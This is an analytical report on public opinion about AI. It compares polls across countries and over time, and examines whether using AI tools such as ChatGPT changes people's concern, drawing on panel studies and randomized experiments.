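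That result can be reconciled with the polls. The model predicts an overall score covering 16 concerns, and the parties could differ on a few of them without differing much on the total. Pew found a gap of only 1 point between the parties in 2025. A gap can also matter politically while explaining little of the variation between individuals. If two groups of equal size were 61% and 44% concerned, like YouGov's liberals and conservatives, group membership would explain only about 3% of that variation, because both groups would include many worried and many unworried people.

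But the test measured only whether politics predicts concern at one moment. Nobody seems to have directly tested why the parties' positions changed. To help find out, researchers could tell a random half of their respondents that the president supports rapid AI development, tell the other half nothing, and then ask both halves Pew's question. If hearing about the president's support made Republicans less concerned and Democrats more concerned, that would be good evidence that people take cues on AI from party leaders. It still wouldn't show how much of the change since 2023 happened this way.

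## Have other countries moved the same way?

Americans became more concerned about AI in 2023, then seem to have relaxed a little, and were more negative again by 2026. Few other countries have comparable polls. Most international surveys measure concern in each country on a single date, so they can't show whether it is rising or falling. Where pollsters have repeated their questions, the results don't follow the American pattern closely. South Koreans have become more positive about AI's effect on their society since 2023, while opinion in the European Union as a whole has hardly moved.

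### The most and least concerned countries

In 2025 Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that, across the countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI. According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), the share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%), so American opinion is a poor guide to how worried people are elsewhere.

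"More excited" was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries, even those where concern was low. In 15 of them, the most common answer was equally excited and concerned. Even among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, only 39% were more excited than concerned. In several countries, older or less educated people were more likely to give no answer. These groups tend to be more concerned when they do answer, so low concern figures there may partly reflect missing opinions.

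The polling company Ipsos asks different questions in its yearly AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in its latest wave. It asks people whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, separately, excited. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that on average 50% of people were nervous. In Britain, 62% were nervous and only 29% were excited.

Britain looks less unusual in Pew's survey, where 47% of women and 32% of men were more concerned than excited. That works out at about 40% overall, above the median but clearly below the American figure. Britons were closer to Americans in a third survey, by the pollster Mandate. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in seven other European countries. Britons were relatively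 worried in all three surveys, but how worried depended on the question.

### Online samples in poorer countries

Ipsos surveys people mainly online. This method can in principle reach nearly everyone in a rich country, but in a poorer country it leaves out many people, who differ systematically from the rest of the population.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) suggests that surveys conducted only online could overstate optimism about AI. The foundation, a British safety charity, paid Gallup to interview 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories in 2021, mostly using random samples and including many people who were not online. Gallup asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Among those with internet access, 44% expected it to help and 26% expected harm. Among those without, 28% expected help and 32%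 expected harm.

In Southern Asia, only 31% of people had used the internet in the previous 30 days. If the 16-point gap in optimism applied there, even a flawless survey of internet users would overstate the share expecting AI to help by about 11 points (0.69 × 16). Online panels also attract people who like technology, which would add to the error. But internet access has been spreading quickly, so the problem should be smaller now than in 2021.

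This is a reason for caution about Southeast Asia, which usually ranks among the most optimistic regions in Ipsos's surveys. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter in Stanford HAI's yearly review of AI, reports that more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to profoundly change their lives within three to five years. That isn't quite optimism, since a person who expects to lose their job to AI would agree too. And when Gallup asked its question across the whole region in 2021, only about a third of people thought AI would mostly help. The years and questions differ, so the contrast can't be attributed entirely to online sampling, but a ranking of countries by optimism is much less reliable than it looks when some samples cover a whole population and others only its better-connected part.

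### What has changed worldwide

The World Risk Poll would be the best source for a global trend, but it has only two published readings on AI, both from before ChatGPT. In countries that took part both times, the share of people who expected AI to mostly help went from 40% in 2019 to 39% in 2021, and the share who expected it to mostly harm went from 30% to 28%.

Views may have changed in particular regions even though the world figure was stable, but this is far from certain. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* describes an Oxford analysis of the 2019 data in which 47% of North Americans and 49% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean expected mostly harm. In the foundation's 2021 results, the figure was 34% for both the United States and Latin America. Falls of that size in two regions with little more than a tenth of the world's people would barely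 change the global figure.

But the whole difference could have come from how the analysts counted answers. In 2021, about three in ten people had no opinion or didn't know. If the Oxford researchers left such people out, the American figure to compare with their 47% would be about half, not 34%. Gallup had also changed the format. In 2019 it asked people to judge three things, with AI last, after genetically modified food and nuclear power. In 2021 it asked about AI in a separate question.

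Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists no AI question for 2023 or 2025, although a note beside the 2019 version seems to refer to a repeat in 2023. The poll continued, with 143,459 interviews in 140 countries and territories in 2025. An added AI question would have shown how opinion in dozens of poorer countries changed after ChatGPT. No other survey with random samples covers nearly as many of these countries.

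That leaves Ipsos as the main source for worldwide change since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, though not uniformly. Nervousness also rose, to 52% in 2025. Both can rise at once because Ipsos asks about them separately, whereas Pew makes people choose which feeling is stronger. More people may now find AI both useful and unsettling.

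The latest average for nervousness is 50%, 2 points lower than in 2025. Ipsos expanded its survey from 30 countries to 32, so the drop could come from the countries it added and isn't evidence that people worldwide have become less nervous.

### The European Union since 2017

Eurobarometer interviewed 26,415 people across the EU in April and May 2024 for *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025). In the survey, 62% had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace and 32% had a negative one. Compared with an earlier survey, the positive share rose by 1 percentage point and the negative share by 2, while "don't know" answers fell by 3.

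The earlier positive share must have been 61%. That matches the 2017 survey discussed in connection with AlphaGo, so Eurobarometer probably used that survey for the comparison. If so, European opinion was almost as favourable a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch as it had been more than five years before the launch. The comparison is loose if people in 2017 were thinking of robots and AI in general and not only at work. Adults in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, became less willing to let AI make decisions after ChatGPT's launch. Something similar could have happened in neighbouring countries and faded by 2024.

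The EU total also combines countries that moved differently. In Austria the positive share rose by 7 points, to 62%, probably more than chance would produce in samples of about 1,000. The share of Austrians with a *very* negative view also rose, by 3 points.

Other European surveys from about this time found roughly similar levels of pessimism, at about a third of respondents. *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, by Verian, the company that carries out Eurobarometer's interviews, reports that in autumn 2024, 35% of EU citizens expected AI to have a negative effect on daily life over the next 20 years and 55% expected a positive one. The negative share was close to the 32% who were negative about AI at work and the 35% in Mandate's survey who thought its effects were already negative, although the three questions were quite different. In the United States, the negative share in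 2026 ranged from 39% to 55%, depending on the question.

### South Korea: more hope, and about as much fear

South Korea has one of the more detailed national survey series outside the United States. Hankook Research, a polling company, has asked 1,000 adults about AI several times since January 2020. It uses quotas for region, sex and age and sends the questionnaire by text message and email. The figures come from *2025년 인공지능 인식조사* ("2025 survey of perceptions of AI") (이, 2025). A dash marks a year for which the report gives no figure.

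| | Jan 2020 | Apr 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in AI | 78% | 71% | 79% | 75% |
| Notice AI's progress in daily life | 64% | 69% | 78% | 76% |
| **Agree that AI will…** | | | | |
| drive the country's economic growth | 85% | 77% | 74% | 81% |
| benefit humanity | 87% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| raise the quality of life | 84% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| widen the gap between rich and poor | 70% | 68% | 64% | 68% |
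| make invasion of privacy worse | – | 72% | 71% | 77% |
| weaken human abilities | – | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| **AI's effect on society now** | | | | |
| Positive | – | 61% | 66% | 70% |
| Negative | – | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| **Feel about AI's progress** | | | | |
| Hopeful expectation | – | 77% | 82% | 79% |
| Fear | – | 58% | 61% | 60% |

The margin of error for a change between two of these surveys is about 4 points, if we treat them as simple random samples.

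Interest in AI was 7 points lower in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, than in January 2020. The launch may still have drawn attention to AI, because the surveys were more than three years apart and interest might have been even lower in 2022 and already rising by April 2023. By June 2024, interest had returned to its January 2020 level. The share of people who noticed AI's progress in their own lives rose from 64% in 2020 to 78% in 2024, with most of the increase coming after April 2023.

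South Koreans also expected less from AI in April 2023 than in 2020. Part of the fall occurred because Hankook added a "don't know" option after the 2020 survey. About 4% of people chose it for each of the three hopeful statements. Among those who gave an opinion, agreement that AI would raise the quality of life still fell from 84% to 75%, and agreement with the other two statements fell by 5 or 6 points. South Koreans may therefore have cooled toward AI at about the time that Americans became more concerned, but these surveys can only date the change to between 2020 and 2023. Agreement that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor did not rise in the same period.

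After that the two countries diverged. The share of South Koreans who thought AI was having a positive effect on society grew by 9 points in two years, and the share who saw a positive effect on their own life grew by 13, from 39% to 52%. Nearly all of the increase came from people who had seen the effect as neither positive nor negative. Very few saw it as negative in any year. But fear held steady at around 60%, and worries about privacy and human abilities rose by 6 and 7 points in the last year alone. 이 describes this as expectation and concern side by side. South Koreans still worry about AI, but the benefits they see in it have grown faster than the harms.

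In Hankook's June 2025 survey, 60% of South Koreans said they felt fear about AI, while 16% told Pew that year that they were more concerned than excited. These results are compatible because Hankook asked about each emotion separately and counted anyone who felt it at least to some degree, so a person could report both fear and hope, and many did. Comparing Hankook's result for South Korea with Pew's for the United States would make South Korea seem the more frightened country.

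Age also matters differently in the two countries. In June 2025, 46% of South Koreans under 30 felt fear, compared with 66% of those in their fifties and of those aged 70 or over. The youngest group had only 153 people, so its figure could be off by about 8 points, but that is too little to explain the 20-point gap. Concern was rising among young Americans by then.

These results stop in June 2025. They therefore can't show how South Koreans responded to the systems released later that year or in 2026.

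### Britain after 2023

Britons became more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023, according to both YouGov and the government's attitudes tracker. There is good evidence that concern has been high since then, but much weaker evidence of how it has changed.

The largest recent source is a new survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), which collected usable answers from 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. The department wrote to randomly chosen addresses, and at least one person replied from about a quarter of the households. Of the adults who answered, 97% were aware of AI and 59% had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in the previous three months. The most commonly chosen benefit was easier access to information or advice (47%), but 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. This was the survey's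 first year, so it can't yet show change over time. Its questions about particular benefits and risks are also hard to compare with the old tracker's rating from 0 to 10.

An April 2026 survey of 2,000 people for King's College London found more negative attitudes. In it, 48% would rather avoid AI, 41% were afraid of it, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Yet 43% expected to use it in the future and 26% did not. Presumably some people expect to use AI even though they would rather avoid it, perhaps because of their job.

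YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising worry in its title. YouGov published it in a week when public warnings about AI were in the news, which may have raised worry temporarily. The high levels of worry in the other British surveys are consistent with an increase since 2023, but also with worry having risen mostly by 2023 and stayed level since.

### No sound series for China

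China weighs heavily in any global average, and its people seem to be among the most favourable to AI. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 56% of Chinese respondents expected AI mostly to help and 13% expected it mostly to harm. The Next Web puts the share expecting harm in 2019 at 9%. The two harm figures may have been calculated differently, and both predate ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1, so they can't show how Chinese attitudes changed after those releases.

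No reliable series appears to show how Chinese opinion has changed since 2021. Gallup has continued to survey China for the World Risk Poll, but in 2023 and 2025 it used volunteers from commercial online panels, with quotas for age, gender, region and education, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). If Gallup asked the AI question again, a change from 2021 might therefore reflect the different sample. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. In China, Gallup was unable to ask its questions about discrimination at all. Chinese optimism may still be sincere, since in 2021 optimists outnumbered pessimists by even wider margins in Japan and South Korea, where people can criticise their governments openly.

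### Why some countries worry more

The World Risk Poll's 2021 results are useful for testing the usual explanations because people in both rich and poor countries answered the same question.

| | AI will mostly help | AI will mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70% | 15% |
| Japan | 62% | 13% |
| Germany | 59% | 20% |
| China | 56% | 13% |
| United States | 32% | 34% |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% |
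| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% |

Income explains some of this. The most pessimistic regions were in Africa, and nearly all the most optimistic countries were rich. But Americans, who are richer than almost anyone else in the table, gave about the same answers as Southern Asians. In Pew's later survey, the two least concerned countries were India and South Korea, which have very different incomes. Attitudes are linked to social position more consistently within countries than between them. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned.

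Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that people are more positive about AI in countries that lead in developing it, because they expect to share in the profits. South Korea, Japan, China and Germany fit this idea. The United States is an exception, despite having more private investment in AI than nearly any other country. The foundation suggests that religion is part of the reason. Of Americans who said that religion was important in their daily lives, 25% expected AI mostly to help, compared with 43% of other Americans. Religion was important to 58% of Americans, 31% of people in Northern and Western Europe, and 17% in Eastern Asia.

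Religion could explain about 5 points of the 16-point gap between Americans (32%) and Northern and Western Europeans (48%) in the share expecting AI to help. If Americans were only as religious as Northern and Western Europeans, but religious and non-religious Americans kept their separate views of AI, the American share would be 0.31 × 25 + 0.69 × 43, or about 37%. By the same calculation, religion could explain 7 or 8 points of the 25-point gap with Eastern Asia. Even these estimates assume that religion itself causes the difference in views, but it might stand in for something else, such as age or where people live. Non-religious Americans were less optimistic than Northern and Western Europeans as a whole, so most of the gap has another cause.

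The age of a country's population doesn't explain it either. Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world, yet it was among the most optimistic countries in 2021. Within most of the countries Pew surveyed, however, adults aged 50 and over were more concerned than those under 35. In Greece, 59% of the older group were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of the younger group. Older Americans gave answers much like those of older Greeks in 2025, but the United States stood apart because nearly half of its young adults were also more concerned than excited.

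Trust in government is a plausible influence, since people who expect the state to keep AI under control have less to fear from it. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, found that more people trust their own country to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. Testing the explanation would require comparing that trust with concern about AI country by country, while allowing for other differences. The South Korean results suggest that the link is weak at best. In June 2025, only 23% of South Koreans thought their country was preparing well for the problems AI might cause, and 50% thought it wasn't, yet 70% considered AI's effect on society positive. The question was about the country rather than the government specifically, but the results still show that people can welcome AI without believing that anyone has its risks under control. Both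 views did become more common over time, with the share who thought the country was preparing well rising from 12% in 2023.

How fairly a society treats people may affect some groups' views of AI more than it affects the national average. Norway, Denmark and Sweden were among the most optimistic countries in 2021, but people there who had experienced discrimination over their race, nationality, skin colour or sex were at least 10 percentage points more likely than others to expect AI to do mostly harm. Worldwide, the gap was 3 points.

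The media explanation is the hardest to judge. People in the United States, Britain and Australia are all fairly worried about AI, and they share much of the same English-language coverage. But people in Italy, Greece and Brazil are about as concerned as Americans, and those countries have their own news media in their own languages. Coverage there might be equally alarming for separate reasons. To find out, researchers would have to measure the tone of AI news in many countries over the same period and compare it with polls taken at the end.

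Familiarity with technology seems to explain differences in attitudes between individuals better than differences between countries. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of those who were online less often. South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were twice as likely to be mainly excited as those who had heard a little. But Britain is one of the more nervous countries, even though most adults there have recently used generative AI. The United States isn't among the least worried countries either, although many Americans are online all day. Either exposure to AI has a weaker effect than the comparisons between individuals suggest, or something else in these countries outweighs it.

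## Does using AI raise or lower concern?

Surveys of individuals seem to contradict each other about how using AI affects people's views. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 American citizens from 7 to 11 April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. NORC, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Its results give the opposite impression, with 66% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives expecting it to make society better over the next 20 years, compared with 19% of those who never used it.

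The studies conflict partly because they asked different questions. The rest of the conflict arises because people choose whether to use AI, so users and non-users already differed before the users started.

### Fear of extinction, trust and jobs

The table compares the most frequent users in each survey with people who never used AI. "Frequent" means using AI somewhat or very often for YouGov and daily for NORC.

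| Survey | View | Frequent users | Never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 63% | 37% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that nuclear weapons will | 70% | 69% |
| NORC, November 2025 | Trust information from AI some or a lot | 80% | 20% |
| NORC, November 2025 | AI will make society better | 66% | 19% |
| NORC, November 2025 | AI will make society worse | 31% | 65% |

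Frequent users seem to have been both hopeful and fearful in spring 2023. About six weeks after the extinction poll, 52% of them thought AI text generation would be good for society. Differences in pollster or year therefore don't fully explain the different results.

Trust is the hardest of these measures to interpret. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence in AI and that trust and use reinforce each other. That may be right, but people who don't believe what a chatbot tells them have little reason to keep using it, so the 60-point gap in trust could exist even if using AI had never changed how much anyone trusted it.

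Worry about jobs follows a third pattern. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 49% of white-collar workers and 18% of blue-collar workers used AI to help them do their jobs. White-collar workers were more concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete (32% against 22%, a gap only just outside the margin of error), but they were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives (43% against 32%). The two groups hardly differed on whether AI would reduce the number of jobs overall. White-collar workers may worry more about their own jobs because they have seen what AI can do, or because chatbots do office work and not manual work. A University of South Carolina survey of Americans similarly found that people in knowledge and creative professions were especially alert to job losses, although people with favourable views of AI generally worried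 less about them.

### Who chooses to use AI

Age is the most obvious difference between users and non-users. Young people are the most likely to use AI, and in YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But age can't explain the whole gap. Even if every frequent user had been under 30, age alone would have led to only 60% of them being concerned, and frequent users were of all ages.

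Frequent users were also more concerned than never-users about some of the other threats on YouGov's list, which included asteroids, pandemics and an alien invasion. Using AI is unlikely to increase concern about asteroids, so some of the gap in concern about AI probably reflects what sort of people took up AI early. Careless respondents, who might claim both to use everything and to worry about everything, are a less likely explanation, because they should also have raised frequent users' concern about nuclear weapons, which was almost the same as everyone else's.

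The people who don't use AI have changed since April 2023, when ChatGPT was just over four months old and many Americans had not yet tried it. By 2026, non-users had more often chosen not to use it. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked people who never use chatbots why. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next. Less than a third said not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to use one in the next year.

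In June 2026, Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 British adults for King's College London. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, most often because of privacy and security. If people who dislike AI stop using it, the remaining users will look more favourable even if using AI changed nobody's mind. This could help explain why users looked more worried than non-users in 2023 and more hopeful in 2025, though the two surveys also asked about different things.

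Researchers can try to remove such differences statistically. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses an American survey from August 2024 to compare users of generative AI with non-users of the same age, gender, race, education, income, region and political ideology. Users' odds of giving a more negative answer about AI's impact were about 42% lower. If half of non-users expected a negative impact, about 37% of otherwise similar users would.

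That gap is sizeable, about as large as the one between men and women in the same model. But the paper acknowledges that the gap fits two explanations equally well. Using AI might make people optimistic, or optimists might be more willing to use it. The model adjusts for age and income, which the survey recorded, but it couldn't adjust for what people thought of AI before they first tried it.

### What should happen as use spreads

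The two explanations make different predictions about the future. Imagine a population in which 40% of people use AI and 60% don't, with the levels of extinction concern that YouGov found in each group. Overall concern would be

0.4 × 63 + 0.6 × 37 = 47.4%

which is close to the 46% that YouGov found among all its respondents. Now suppose that the share of users doubles to 80%. If use itself causes the extra concern, the new users become as worried as the old ones:

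0.8 × 63 + 0.2 × 37 = 57.8%

If worried people are choosing to use AI and using it doesn't change their opinions, overall concern stays at 47.4% as more people start using it, but the gap between users and non-users shrinks. If the new users are typical of former non-users, average concern among users falls from 63% to 50%, because there are now as many new users as early ones.

Real populations have more than two groups, and opinion changes for other reasons, but the example shows roughly how large an effect to look for. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT was 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, when the question changed slightly. If becoming a user raised extinction concern by 26 points, the 16-point growth in use between 2023 and 2025 should have added about 4 points to the national figure. But YouGov's measure was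 3 points lower in June 2025 than in April 2023. Something else could have lowered concern over the same period, and the usage figures include people who tried ChatGPT only once. Still, the trend does not support the idea that using AI makes people fear extinction.

Concern about AI in daily life, as measured by the Pew Research Center, was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023, while ChatGPT use grew by 26 percentage points over roughly the same period. This trend supports neither the idea that using AI raises concern nor the idea that it lowers it. If becoming a user made people 26 points more or less likely to be concerned, Pew's figure would have moved by about 7 points. Use could still have a large effect, but only if an equally large influence moved concern in the opposite direction.

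The same arithmetic gives a much clearer answer about the jump in concern after ChatGPT's launch. Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, when only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT. For personal use to have caused the whole rise, about 14 of every 18 users would have had to become mostly concerned about AI because they tried the chatbot. No study has found an effect nearly that large. Most of the Americans who became more worried in 2023 must have done so without using ChatGPT, or for reasons that had little to do with using it.

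NORC's data are a weak test of whether using AI makes people more hopeful. The share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. But if views within each usage group had stayed as they were in August, this shift would have cut the share expecting AI to make society worse only from about 54% to 51%, a change too small for a sample of about 1,100 to detect reliably. NORC also first asked about society in August, and use hardly grew between then and November, so the stability of opinion over those three months is little evidence of how use affects opinion.

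Any such calculation depends on who counts as a user. In early 2026, 51% of Americans told Pew they did not use chatbots. Yet only 31% said they never used AI tools in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), and 27% told Quinnipiac they had never used them. Many people who avoid chatbots still encounter AI elsewhere, since 60% of adults in Pew's survey read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

### The same Danes before and after ChatGPT

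The best non-experimental evidence comes from a health survey in central Denmark, because it recorded people's views before ChatGPT existed. In spring 2022 and again in 2024, researchers asked the same 5,899 people whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. In 2024 they also asked whether people had used ChatGPT. They counted the 1,195 people (20%) who had at least tried it as users, but only 155 of them used it often.

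These results describe older people with an interest in health research better than they describe Danes in general. The original survey, in 2020, went to 90,854 people aged 18 to 74, half with diabetes and half without, matched by age, sex and municipality. About 14% agreed to take part in further studies, and fewer than half of those answered both times. Users were 61 on average and non-users were 66.

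Future users already had different views in 2022.

| Answer in spring 2022 | Later used ChatGPT | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 62% | 35% |
| Benefits equal risks | 17% | 19% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Don't know | 19% | 43% |

Months before ChatGPT launched, the people who would become users were already 27 points more favourable than those who would not. A pollster who first compared the two groups two years later would also have found users much more favourable, but might have credited ChatGPT. The earlier gap is clear evidence that people who like AI are more likely to try it.

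The researchers compared people who had given the same answer in 2022 to see whether using ChatGPT affected their views. Among those who had said "don't know", 29% of the 226 who later used ChatGPT had switched to "benefits outweigh risks" by 2024, compared with 14% of the 2,010 who didn't use it. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, users' odds of switching to this answer rather than staying unsure were 3.2 times those of non-users (95% interval 2.3 to 4.4).

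Among people who already had an opinion in 2022, ChatGPT users were no more likely than non-users to become more positive or more negative, but they were much less likely to slip back to "don't know". Using ChatGPT may therefore have helped people form and keep a view more than it changed existing views. Some unsure users may also have moved toward pessimism. When the researchers left out the weights that made the sample more like the wider population, unsure people who used ChatGPT were more likely than other unsure people to adopt every kind of definite view, including that the risks outweigh the benefits.

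Even if use caused the whole difference among unsure people, it affected only about 34 of them (an extra 15% of 226), or 3% of all users in the study. Meanwhile, the sample as a whole became more cautious. The share who thought that the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who thought the opposite doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. Users also became more cautious, but less so than the whole sample.

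Comparing people who gave the same starting answer is much better than comparing all users with all non-users, but other differences can remain. The adjustment accounts for age, sex, education and health, and the first survey accounts for stated opinion. Neither accounts for a general interest in technology, a job that involves computers or a friend who recommends ChatGPT. "Don't know" also covered a wide range of people in 2022, because the researchers recorded that answer for anyone who had never heard of AI. Those in this group who went on to use ChatGPT may have been better informed than the rest, and closer to a favourable opinion from the start.

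Another problem is that the researchers measured ChatGPT use only in 2024, at the same time as people's new opinions, so they couldn't tell which came first. Someone could have warmed to AI in 2023 after reading about it and tried ChatGPT as a result. In the data, this person would look the same as someone who warmed to AI because they used ChatGPT.

### Experiments that gave people AI

Random assignment deals with all of these problems, including differences that questionnaires don't measure. If researchers decide by chance who uses AI, the two groups should start with similar views, so a later difference should come from using it.

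*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, run in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age Britons who had ChatGPT accounts and were recruited through YouGov. Everyone did three short work tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They then asked everyone about AI.

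People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some uses of it. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to think that people like them would benefit from AI or that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They were no more or less likely to expect to lose their jobs to technology. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted in advance that using AI would make people more negative and more afraid for their jobs, so they are unlikely to have designed the study to favor AI.

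This result makes it much less likely that using AI caused the gap YouGov found in April 2023, when frequent users were more worried about humanity's survival. When people were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, using it reduced their agreement that AI threatens humanity. The two studies asked different questions in different countries, but it would be strange for use to raise one worry by 26 points and lower such a similar one.

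The effect may not last or apply to everyone. The participants answered minutes after finishing tasks that the researchers had chosen to show what ChatGPT could do, and they had no time to discover its mistakes. All of them already had accounts, although 23% said they never used them. Haslberger and colleagues argue that complete beginners would be more impressed, but people without accounts might also be more likely to dislike AI and stay unimpressed. Even a lasting effect would change national opinion only modestly. If another 40% of the population took up AI and each new user became 7 to 10 points less likely to see a threat, the national figure would fall by 3 or 4 points.

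A smaller experiment suggests that some of the effect is limited to attitudes toward the chatbot itself. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) studied 220 people in April 2023. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and others didn't. Those who talked to it feared it less, enjoyed it more, and had a more critical and realistic idea of its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in medicine, but not of AI in more abstract or speculative areas, and they became no more hopeful about what AI might do for society. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 110 people, so the experiment could easily have missed effects of the size that Haslberger and colleagues found.

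Two other experiments also found little change in broader opinion. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested four kinds of AI help for people in online discussions, including a chat tool, feedback and suggestions. In the published results for one question about AI, none of the four changed people's answers by a statistically significant amount.

The other study, which King's College London publicised in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, tested what happens when AI makes decisions about people. In February 2023, researchers hired Americans on an online job platform and offered them two tasks, one much better paid. They told some workers that an algorithm had decided which task they would get, and others that a member of staff had. The decisions were random. Workers who were told an algorithm had decided were less satisfied and put in less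 effort. Yet several days later they were no more or less willing to let algorithms decide on matters such as parole or food aid, even if the algorithm had supposedly turned them down for the better job. By contrast, reading experts' comments about AI did change workers' views.

People seem to separate their own experience with AI from the question of what role it should have in society. This could explain why Haslberger and colleagues found broader effects than the others did. Their participants answered general questions right after using ChatGPT on work-like tasks, when the experience was fresh and obviously relevant.

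### Months of use

Attitudes might change differently over months of ordinary use, once the novelty wears off. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over several sessions came to see it as more competent and useful and felt closer to it, whichever version they used. That is good evidence of growing attachment to one product, but the researchers studied people's relationship with the chatbot, and people who like a chatbot can hold any opinion of AI's effect on the world.

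Workplace studies often have the same limitation. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of an American state transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. All 16 questions were about Copilot's usefulness, its ease of use, employees' trust in it and their intention to use it, so the survey would have missed any fear of AI in general, even among employees who liked Copilot. Employees received training as well as the tool, so the trial couldn't separate the effects of the two.

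*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed the same 114 people three times over more than a year, measuring their positive and negative attitudes toward AI separately. Their self-reported dependence on AI rose between the second and third surveys. From the first survey to the last, average positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a 5-point scale, and negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. Participants seem to have relied on AI more while feeling less strongly about it either way. The sample is small, and without a comparison group of non-users, it is unclear whether AI use, the passing of time or boredom with the questionnaire explains these changes. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that familiarity must lead to either enthusiasm or alarm.

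### More use and more pessimism in 2026

In Quinnipiac University polls, both AI use and negative views of AI rose in the United States between April 2025 and March 2026.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Know a great deal or a good amount about AI | 47% | 45% |
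| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI will make own job obsolete (workers only) | 21% | 30% |

The number of Americans who tried AI for the first time is too small to explain the rise in pessimism. The share who had never used AI fell by 6 points, while the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 and the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 14. Even if every new user had switched from optimism to pessimism, most of the people who changed their minds about jobs would have been existing users or people who still didn't use AI. Heavier use by existing users could have contributed, but the experiments give little reason to expect it to make people more pessimistic.

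Self-rated knowledge of AI hardly changed over that year, but Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, people who thought they knew more about AI had stronger views, both positive and negative.

| How much people feel they know about AI | A great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
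|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 44% | 44% | 37% | 12% |
| More good than harm in daily life | 40% | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| More harm than good in daily life | 54% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
| No opinion on good or harm | 5% | 8% | 13% | 17% |
| AI's leaders don't represent my interests | 64% | 55% | 43% | 29% |

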